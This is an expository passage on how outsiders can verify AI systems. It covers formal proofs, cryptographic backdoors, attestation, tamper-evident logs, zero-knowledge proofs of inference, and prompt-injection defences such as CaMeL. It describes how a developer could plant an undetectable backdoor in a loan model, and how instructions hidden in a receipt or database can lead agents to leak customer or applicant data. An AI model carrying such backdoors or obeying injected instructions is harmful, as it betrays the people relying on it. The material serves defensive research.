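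The ranges become less informative as they pass through the network. If the next unit subtracts this output from itself, the true answer is always zero, but a method that uses only the ranges gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Over many layers, such errors can make the result useless. More exact methods split the problem into cases according to which units are active, but $n$ units give up to $2^n$ cases.

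In 2022 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The tools had to check whether small changes to individual pictures could change how the classifier labelled them. Some downloadable language models have a trillion parameters or more, thousands of times as many. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that the methods available then could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

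A proof needs a precise specification of the property being proved, so faster tools would solve only part of the problem. "The answer stays the same when a few pixels change" is easy to write as mathematics, but there is no agreed formula for "the agent does not mislead customers". Without one, even a tool that could handle a trillion parameters could not prove that an agent meets this requirement.

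### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an inspector with complete access to a model can still fail to find something the developer has hidden in it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm plants a *backdoor*, a secret way to get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the sum requested. The firm could then charge applicants for this change.

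One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks each application for a valid signature hidden in its small details. If it finds one, it gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an application on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. This protects the backdoor from an inspector who can only send the model inputs, but an inspector who can read the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

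The other constructions work even against an inspector with full access, though Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering, even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. One of these concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers already rely on lattice problems to protect data.

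This also limits verification tools. Suppose a training method produces models whose answers never change when the input is altered slightly, and a dishonest firm can produce undetectable copies whose answers can always be changed this way. A sound tool must never certify the copies. If an efficient tool also regularly certified the honest models, anyone could use its verdicts to detect the supposedly undetectable copies. An efficient tool must therefore also reject nearly all the honest models.

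It is less clear how far the result extends to today's language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that it does not cover a common kind of attack, in which the attacker plants a backdoor only by adding misleadingly labelled examples to the training data. The attack works only if the model learns to recognise the secret trigger from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise the trigger too. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a trigger that is too hard to learn, because the model would not learn it either.

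Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defence improved together when the secret was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an inspector of a new model usually won't have. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or control the randomness in training.

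The result is therefore much more reassuring for a developer who worries that a stranger has tampered with its data than for a regulator who distrusts the developer, because the developer controls the weights and the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the developer prove that it ran the training correctly, with random numbers that an outsider supplied or checked. Their other remedies are weaker because some backdoors survive a little extra training, and adding random noise to the inputs works only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret alterations are.

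The 200-euro limit would still hold if the refund agent's model had a backdoor, because the payment software is separate from the model. But a customer who knew the secret could place a lot of orders and collect up to 200 euros on each.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove limits on an agent's effects as well as its actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a violation is below one in a million.

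A proof about an AI system is easiest to imagine for something like an electricity grid. Engineers have equations for how power flows and can specify a maximum load for each line. A verifier might then show that an AI controller keeps every line within its limit, given an assumption about how much demand can vary.

The world model is the main difficulty. For the refund agent, it would have to describe how often customers lie and how they react to what the agent writes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to be complete, and that its builders can assume the worst where they are unsure. Assuming the worst is reasonable for the grid, but if the shop assumes that any customer may be lying, the only agent it can prove safe is one that never pays on a customer's word. For a chatbot that might manipulate people, the model would need to predict how they respond to persuasion,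 and no existing theory can do that with nearly enough precision.

The programme has since narrowed, at least in Britain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, set up Safeguarded AI, which included plans for a general-purpose method of building such systems with frontier AI. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) reported that it had called off the selection of a team for that part and had broadened its work on tools to cover areas such as software and hardware verification. Since May 2026 the focus has been on those tools and their use in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In a funding call that closed in July, ARIA asked which security-critical systems researchers could verify with today's methods.

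ARIA attributes the change to AI's rapid advance rather than to a failed result, so the change isn't evidence that the original plan was impossible. The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still lists grid balancing and clinical trial design as possible uses. But the programme has moved towards ordinary software, where specifications are easier to write and AI has made proofs much easier to produce.

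### The falling cost of proofs

The effort involved used to be a strong objection to requiring proofs. The best-known verified operating system kernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that proving it correct took roughly 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof. As recently as February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* described human effort as the main obstacle to verifying software on this scale.

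AI agents quickly reduced the cost of such proofs. In September, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reported a proof about xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. Its two authors gave 6,058 prompts to AI agents, which worked for 2,153 hours in total. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting several cloud machines cost extra. These figures exclude the authors' time, and xv6 is simpler than seL4, so the cost isn't directly comparable with seL4's. But the difference is too large for those reasons alone to explain.

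The most ambitious example came in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the app Signal. One agent, with human guidance, wrote the specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and others searched for proofs. The result was about 6.5 million lines long. It applies to the machine code that a processor runs, so it doesn't depend on the compiler having translated the programmers' code correctly.

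The project took four weeks, according to the trade site VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. The team also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved that both versions were insecure. The proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or leaks through timing or power use. The proof required a lot of computing power, which smaller organisations might not be able to afford.

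Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a small program called the *kernel* checks every step and rejects the proof if one is wrong. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) points out that its guarantees hold whatever its language model does. Its proving agent cost an average of $0.36 per statement for one set of programs and $1.03 for another, plus $0.12 to $0.17 for preparation.

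People do have to trust the specification. For Signal, the specifications and the description of the processor came to about 26,000 lines, only 0.4% of the length of the proofs but more than twice the length of seL4's code. Humans reviewed every specification. AI can also help write specifications, and *SpecAgent* (2026) generated them for an average of 62 cents in model fees. However, an AI-written specification might omit the requirement the public cares about most, and the kernel would not detect the omission.

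This makes it reasonable for a regulator to ask for a proof of a payment checkpoint, which is much smaller than Signal's encryption code, but it doesn't make the model any easier to verify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly argues that formal verification can't remove every risk but can secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components around an AI system, and that AI-written code may make it practical on a large scale.

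### Provable, testable or neither

When a property can't be proved, testing can still give statistical evidence for it. If an agent passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, an inspector can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time, because $(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$. This holds only if real use resembles the tests and the agent can't tell the two apart.

The table applies these distinctions to the refund agent. "Provable" assumes that every relevant action goes through the verified software and that this software is the version running.

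| Property | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No order receives more than 200 euros without a valid approval | Provable | The software has the amounts and the signature |
| Every payment appears in the log | Provable | The software can refuse to pay until it has written the entry |
| No new payment starts once the payment software has received a stop command | Provable | The software can check for the command before each payment |
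| The agent gains no new tool without approval | Provable | The software can treat each new connection as an action |
| Small changes to a claim don't alter the model's decision | Provable for small networks, otherwise testable only | Methods become too imprecise or too slow as networks grow |
| The agent rarely promises a refund it can't give | Testable only | The property depends on the meaning of what the agent writes |
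| The agent doesn't favour customers from certain postcodes | Testable only, for a large model | An auditor must compare the treatment of similar claims |
| Only customers who are entitled receive money | Neither, from messages alone | True and false claims can look identical; with signed records, engineers can prove that the software pays only when a record exists |
| A finished model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor | Neither, in general | A test may find a backdoor, but passing it doesn't show that there is none |
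| 200 euros is the right limit | Neither | People have to weigh the costs and decide |

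## How an outsider can check a system without trusting its owner

Every proof about the refund agent's payment software assumes that the shop runs the software somebody verified. A dishonest shop could replace it with another version, and an honest one might do so by accident while fixing a bug. An inspector who doesn't want to rely on the shop's word has four questions:

1. Which system is running?
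2. Is it the one that passed the test?
3. What has it done?
4. Were its limits active at the time?

The shop could answer all four in a letter, but a false letter would look the same as a true one. Several AI companies already ask customers to accept a similar promise, "zero data retention", which means that they won't keep what a customer sends. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers have no evidence that the software enforces this. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models, including on requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to such companies, then stopped listing 125 of their services as eligible for zero retention.

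### From publishing code to proving claims

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that making owners publish their code, for years the usual remedy for secretive software, is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code. A tax authority that published its method for choosing whom to audit would help tax cheats, and a taxpayer who read the method still couldn't tell whether the authority had used it in her case.

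"Accountable Algorithms" proposes designing systems that can prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that the owner fixed the rules in advance and applied them consistently. An outsider can confirm this even if the rules stay secret.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from single decisions to everything AI developers say about their work. It proposed that developers make *verifiable claims*, meaning falsifiable statements that others can test against evidence. Its suggestions included outside audits, logs of what a system does, and security features in AI chips. Most of the techniques were already known, but few people had applied them to AI. Demonstrations on large language models are much more recent.

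### Sealing the tested version

A *cryptographic commitment* lets the inspector check later whether a piece of software is the one she tested, without the shop having to publish it. It works as follows:

1. On the day of the test, the shop combines the software file with a secret random number and runs both through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code.
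2. The shop gives the code to the inspector. She can't work out anything about the software from it.
3. If a dispute arises, a court orders the shop to hand over the file and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the code and see whether it matches.

Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed envelope. The shop can't change the contents once the envelope is sealed, but it could have sealed nonsense or claim to have lost the random number. An outsider would then know the shop had misbehaved, but not how. They suggest that the authorities punish the shop and assume the worst about the missing file, much as courts do when someone destroys evidence. The technique therefore relies on a court that can order the shop to open the envelope.

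A commitment also doesn't show that the shop is using the sealed file. Many American jurisdictions require voting machines to run certified software, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials under pressure to add functions or fix bugs have often used updated, uncertified versions. A dispute over late updates in Ohio reached federal court in 2012.

### Asking the hardware what is running

*Attestation* addresses this gap. It is a signed statement, produced by hardware, of which software is running on a machine. The chip's maker builds in a secret key that the machine's owner should be unable to extract. For the refund agent, the steps would be:

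1. The inspector records the hash of the payment software she approved.
2. When the shop's machine starts, the chip computes hashes of the software as it loads.
3. The inspector sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs the hashes together with this number, so that the shop can't reuse a statement from last month.
4. She checks the signature using the maker's public key and compares the hashes with her own record.

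The software runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, which is a part of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts. The enclave should prevent even the machine's owner from reading the software's data or altering the software while it runs.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a language model when its developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test. When a member of the public later uses the model, another enclave loads it only if its hash matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a statement linking it to the model and the model's score.

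The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip, so it leaves out the cost of the enclave. Most of the difference comes from doing without a graphics chip, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

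The model fit into the enclave only after it was compressed. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model. The protocol lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, and then offer the full model to the public based on the compressed one's audit. This seems risky because the signatures prove only where the compressed model came from, and the two models may still behave differently on the dangerous requests that the auditor cares about.

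Apple already runs a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for a phone. It publishes the software its servers run, and the phone sends data only to a server that can attest to running a published version. Schnabl and colleagues cite it as a precedent for letting anyone inspect the exact software behind an attestation. The service shows that attestation can work at scale, though Apple uses it to protect privacy, not to show that a model has passed a safety test.

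### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation moves trust from the machine's owner to the company that made the chip. If someone steals the chipmaker's keys, or the chipmaker cooperates with the owner, the attestations become worthless. Researchers have also broken enclaves, for example by giving the processor false information about where its memory is. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. But this gives thieves more places to attack, and a single broken enclave could reveal both the model and the test.

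The problem is worse between governments. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe agreements under which states might need to verify that powerful models go into wide use only after their risks have been evaluated. A government would probably not accept an attestation from a chip designed in a rival state, or from one that the rival's engineers could take apart in their own laboratory.

Even a perfect attestation only identifies software, without showing whether it is any good. Kroll and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. A car on the road could have produced an accurate attestation that it was running exactly the software that had passed those tests.

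The same software can also deserve more confidence in one place than in another. In an example from *The AI Evaluability Gap*, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised trial and records every time a doctor overrules it, while the other has only the accuracy figure. Attestation would produce the same result at both hospitals, but only the first could show that the model improves on previous care.

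### A log that shows alterations

The inspector also asks for the system's log to see what it has done. Brundage and colleagues cite aircraft flight recorders as a precedent and urge standards bodies to develop similar requirements for AI in safety-critical uses. The EU's draft logging standard would supply some of these requirements, but the owner of a log could edit it.

A *hash chain* makes editing detectable because the code for each entry depends on all the entries before it. A toy version can replace the hash function with simple arithmetic that starts from a code of zero and, for each entry, multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new payment in euros and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the shop paid 180, 950 and 60 euros, and later changes the 950 to 95 to hide that the second payment exceeded the limit.

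| Entry | Payment in euros | Code in the original log | Code after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 950, altered to 95 | 210 | 355 |
| 3 | 60 | 530 | 545 |

If the inspector received the code 530 on the day of the payments, she can recompute the chain, get 545 instead, and know that somebody has changed the log. She needs to keep only the latest code, even if the log has 50,000 entries a week.

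The shop could defeat this toy arithmetic by also changing the last payment from 60 to 45 euros, which would bring the final code back to 530. A real hash function prevents this because nobody knows how to find a replacement entry that produces the right code.

The inspector must also get the codes promptly, since a shop that keeps them to itself can alter an entry and recompute every code from that point on. If the shop sends her a code every midnight, it can still rewrite that day's entries before sending it.

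A hash chain protects the entries in a log, but it doesn't reveal payments that were never logged or entries that were false from the start. The inspector therefore still needs the shop's bank statement, which is useful because the shop doesn't write it.

### Proving a computation without revealing it

An owner may need to show that it applied a rule correctly while keeping the rule or the data secret. Kroll and colleagues propose publishing separate commitments to the decision rule, the facts of the case and the outcome, each of which fixes its contents without revealing them. A *zero-knowledge proof* then shows that the rule, applied to those facts, gives that outcome, while all three stay hidden. If a lender uses the same commitment to its rule for every applicant, each applicant can check that it applied the same rule to everyone. The lender could also prove that an applicant's score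 would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different.

It may seem impossible to check a computation without seeing it. Many modern systems do so roughly as follows:

1. The owner records every intermediate result and encodes the record so that a single false step would spoil a large part of it.
2. The owner commits to the encoded record.
3. The checker picks places at random, and the owner opens only those. If each check had an even chance of exposing a false record, 100 checks would miss it with a probability of $2^{-100}$.
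4. To keep the record secret, the owner mixes random numbers into it beforehand, so that the opened places reveal nothing about the original.

Software usually derives the random choices from a hash of the commitment, so the owner can't choose them and anyone can check the proof later without contacting the owner.

### What proofs about language models cost

These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Two systems from November 2026 are far more capable. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover meant for models whose weights are public. Anthropic and several universities built FlashProve, which also keeps the weights secret. The figures for FlashProve come mainly from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

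| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token |
| Cost compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 44 tokens a second | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
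| Time to check it on one processor core | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

The cost ratios are not directly comparable, because each team measured against a different way of running the model.

Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If every refund took one such request, the online shop would pay $3,200 a week to prove all 50,000. It could spend much less by committing to the inputs and outputs of every request and letting the inspector choose 500 at random afterwards. Those proofs would cost $32. If the shop had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, her chance of catching it would be

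$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

Random sampling was poor at finding the agent's 50 wrong refunds among 50,000, but it works well here because one failed proof is enough to expose the shop.

The shop would have to accept some changes to the model. A proof needs a computation with exactly one right answer, but computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so Sable produces proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text, though whole-number versions of other models scored within two percentage points of their originals on two standard tests. An earlier audit of the original model would not automatically apply to the whole-number version.

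Secrecy is another difficulty. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs of Sable's kind would leak a secret model's weights, which would take 40 weeks at 500 proofs a week.

A proof may not cover every way a shop could cheat. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a shop could run its agent repeatedly until it refused a valid claim, then present the refusal as the agent's decision. Sable prevents this by fixing the random choices in advance. FlashProve does not check them, according to Solberg, whose system is a rival. By default, FlashProve proves only one token per request, and if the shop cuts a reply short, the truncated version passes as a complete reply.

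FlashProve's designers verified the protocol with a proof assistant, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that their paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. A bug in the software that produces proofs could leak the weights, but it should not make a false proof pass, because the checker is a separate program.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs that a reply came from a declared model could help verify whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Such proofs could not reveal a stronger, undeclared model that a company used only internally.

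Goldwasser and colleagues suggested proofs about training as a remedy for hidden backdoors. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that such proofs take 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to generate for a 512-token sample on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Developers train the largest models on trillions of tokens, so an inspector could check only a tiny share of the work. Spot checks would catch a developer that had faked much of the training but could easily miss one that had tampered with a few steps.

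### Whether the limits were active

An attestation that the approved payment software is running doesn't prove that the 200-euro limit applied to a particular payment. The software might read its limit from a settings file that the chip never measured. The shop might also have a second machine, with no limit, connected to the same bank account.

Engineers can deal with the settings file by including it in what the chip measures, or by making the software log every change. To deal with the second machine, they could have the approved software create a signing key inside its enclave, and the bank could agree to pay only on instructions signed with that key. Any payment from the account would then have to pass through the software that checks the limit. The shop could still pay from an account at another bank, so somebody has to know which accounts it has.

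*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a post on a European Commission platform, generalises this arrangement. An AI system could compute anything, but its output would take effect only if separate software released the necessary key. The post compares this to HTTPS, the protocol that protects websites, and says both make trust "unnecessary".

The comparison with HTTPS shows how much trust is still needed. A browser accepts a website's certificate because it trusts the organisation that issued it, and browser makers have removed issuers that did their job badly. HTTPS also shows only that a visitor has reached the site named in the address bar, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate.

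### Evidence signed by other parties

A warehouse clerk's signed record can tell the payment software that a lamp is broken. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes requiring signed evidence of this kind from several independent sources. The agent acts as a courier, which collects the evidence but can't carry out the action on its own. For a refund of 350 euros, the process would be:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A checkpoint replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it requires.
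2. The agent asks each source for evidence. The warehouse confirms that a broken lamp came back, and a manager approves the sum. Each signs a statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the statements. The checkpoint verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, it refuses.
4. If the rule allows the refund, the checkpoint makes the payment or gives the agent a permit for that one action. It records the decision in a hash chain.

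An outsider can later repeat the decision from the signed statements and the rule, without examining the agent's reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may release new software only if the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers approved it, and a scan found no serious security flaws.

A customer could not persuade the agent to forge the warehouse's signature, because the agent doesn't have the key. But a signature proves only who made a statement, and the facts can change before the evidence expires. An agent could also carry out a harmful plan through individually permitted steps, and the checkpoint covers only the actions the organisation chooses to include. The paper describes a working prototype but doesn't measure its delays or errors, and it acknowledges that collecting evidence may be too slow and costly for routine actions.

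The sources also have to be independent of the owner, which cryptography can't ensure. In the software example, the tests, the reviewers and the security scanner might all belong to the company that wants to release the product. Separate keys would then protect the company from its agent but give the public little protection from the company.

### The institutions that remain necessary

These techniques leave the inspector less to check, but each still depends on an organisation to act. An independent body has to receive the shop's commitments and log codes on time and notice when one is missing. A court or regulator needs the power to make the shop open a commitment and to get records from the bank. When researchers break an enclave, somebody must decide how quickly to stop accepting attestations from that chip, even if hospitals are using it.

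Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies are still needed to align developers' incentives with the public interest. A developer that can prove many favourable claims has little reason to volunteer one that would embarrass it. The law may therefore have to specify which claims developers must prove.

Kroll and colleagues accept that people must also decide whether the verified rule is lawful and good policy. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, Kim (2017) argued that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. If a lender's rule relies on postcodes that reflect decades of segregation, a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the lender applied the rule to everyone in the same way. But to find the discrimination,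 an auditor would need the lender's data on how different groups of applicants fared.

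## Experiments comparing enforced limits with trained behaviour

A signed log and an attested machine can show that the refund agent's limits were active, but not whether those limits prevent more harm than a well-trained model would avoid by itself. Researchers have compared enforced limits with training most directly on *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads.

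### Prompt injection

Suppose a customer attaches a receipt to her complaint, and the receipt includes a line instructing the shop's AI agent to email her the shop's customer list. The model receives both the shop's instructions and the receipt as text, and it may treat that line as an order. An attacker can do this without access to the shop's computers by putting the instruction in an email, web page or file that the agent reads.

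A developer can train a model to follow its operator's instructions and ignore orders in anything else it reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such defences generally rely on learned behaviour and offer no hard guarantee. The alternative is to restrict the agent with software outside the model.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes the second approach. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is a program that carries out code. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

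1. A planning model reads the shop's instruction and a description of the tools, but nothing from the customer. It writes a short program: fetch the complaint, look up the order, find out whether the customer reports damage, and if so refund the price.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It stores the complaint and the receipt without showing them to the planning model.
3. When a step requires somebody to read the complaint, a second model reads it and returns an answer, such as "damaged". This model has no tools, so a hidden instruction can't make it send an email.
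4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may receive it. It also keeps track of everything computed from that data.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might forbid emailing anything derived from the customer list to an outsider.

The planning model finishes the program before any model reads the receipt, so the hidden line can't add a step to the program. The line can still influence which of the planned steps the interpreter takes. If the receipt leads the second model to classify an intact lamp as broken, the program pays the refund. CaMeL can therefore block a stranger's new instructions but not false information, which no monitor could block either without independent evidence about the lamp.

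### Attacks on older and newer models

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, contains 97 harmless tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might hide in text the agent reads. The tasks are set in a simulated office, bank, messaging service and travel agency. Researchers measure how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how many harmless tasks it completes.

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which a lead agent delegates work to specialists. They paired every task with every hidden goal in the same setting, which gave 949 trials for each model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

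| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The enforced design made a very large difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had almost nothing left to prevent for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models in the experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also has a low figure, though probably more because it is a weak model than because it resists attacks. It completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may also have been unable to complete the attacker's tasks.

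GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable despite its score of zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which attackers adapted their methods to each model and had some success against every frontier model they tried. The benchmark can no longer detect much of a gain from CaMeL on the newest models, so the case for using it there rests mainly on its design, which doesn't depend on anybody having anticipated the attack.

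### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL also makes agents less useful, though the loss seems smaller with stronger models. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as it did without protection.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending the protection to the whole team lowered the share by less than one further point for those two models. The two studies used different tasks, so they can't show exactly how much of the improvement came from better models.

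The loss occurs largely because the planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. It can't look at a tool's output before deciding how to read it, so the researchers had to add a description of the output's format to every tool. Some requests are also very hard to plan. If a manager tells the agent to do whatever a supplier's email asks, nobody can list the steps before reading the email.

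*AgentSys* attributes the loss to such rigid plans and proposes a looser design that keeps the details of each subtask out of the main agent's working memory. Hidden instructions are then less likely to reach the part of the system that makes decisions. Its agent completed slightly more of the harmless tasks than an unprotected one, perhaps because a shorter memory helped it stay on the user's task.

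A shop that used CaMeL with GPT-5.5 might therefore complete at least a tenth fewer tasks, for a gain in security too small for AgentDojo to measure. That could be sensible if the agent moves large sums of money, but not if it drafts replies for staff to check. The 200-euro limit should reduce completed tasks much less than CaMeL does, because it restricts one kind of action and leaves the agent free to plan its work.

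### Gaps between protected agents

The few attacks that succeeded against individually protected agents all had the same cause. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this cause with a request to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a co-worker. One agent reads the database, a lead agent prepares the summary, and a third agent sends it. Someone has hidden an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address.

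CaMeL works correctly in the first two agents, which treat the contents of the database as untrusted. But the lead agent then includes the summary in its request to the third agent, which treats all input from the lead agent as trusted. The third agent accepts the hidden instruction as part of its task, adds a step to its plan and emails the applicants' data to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such team with an untrusted source of data has this weakness. Their solution gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to data as it passes between agents.

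Protecting each agent individually still stops some attacks on teams. It worked in all five trials of an attack that tries to make a database agent open private records. But a regulator who certified each agent separately could approve a team that leaks data, even if every certificate was accurate. The test has to cover the combination of agents the company uses, including any it adds later.

### Evidence in favour of training

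One recent benchmark favours trained resistance. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two enforced controls on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each. One was Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges. The other was a simplified version of CaMeL that derived a policy from the user's request and checked the agent's commands against it. Neither measurably improved security, but Meta-SecAlign, a training-based defence, did.

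Progent also reduced the number of useful tasks completed by 64–75% on three of the four models with available figures. The simplified CaMeL caused a smaller reduction, but had almost no effect on the attacks.

This is weaker evidence against CaMeL than it may seem, because *INFUSE* tested simplified adaptations rather than the full system and limits its conclusions to them. They left out the separation between a planning model and a model that reads untrusted text, which provides most of CaMeL's protection. They also controlled shell commands, which are harder to restrict than something like a refund request with only a few fields. A single shell command can delete a file or send it to another computer, so a rule about commands may be either too loose to stop an attack or too strict for ordinary work. The result is a good reason to test each implementation, since two products could both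 claim to use "enforced limits" and offer very different protection.

Trained defences and filters can also fail when an attacker changes tactics. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks instead of repeating a fixed list, tested a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, together with a filter. The model resisted most of the fixed attacks and the filter blocked the rest, so a company that tested only against those attacks would have found no weakness. Some of the newly generated attacks succeeded even with the filter in place. The filter also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from about 90% to 54%.

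*AutoDojo* also found that attacks generally succeed more often when users leave more of the task to the agent. This is a problem for both approaches. Open-ended requests are also the hardest to plan in advance, so CaMeL is likely to be least useful for them.

### Safeguards against misuse

In prompt injection, a stranger attacks somebody else's agent. Users can also attack a model's safeguards themselves to get help with something dangerous. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a July 2026 comparison of four leading models, using the same tests under the same conditions. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

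Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. FAR.AI estimates that finding a reliable method against either would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model.

The comparison shows that companies selling similar products at the same time differ greatly in how well they protect them, and that an outsider can measure the difference without reading any company's safety policy. It can't show whether training or enforcement works better, because the safeguards tested combine the two. They include refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

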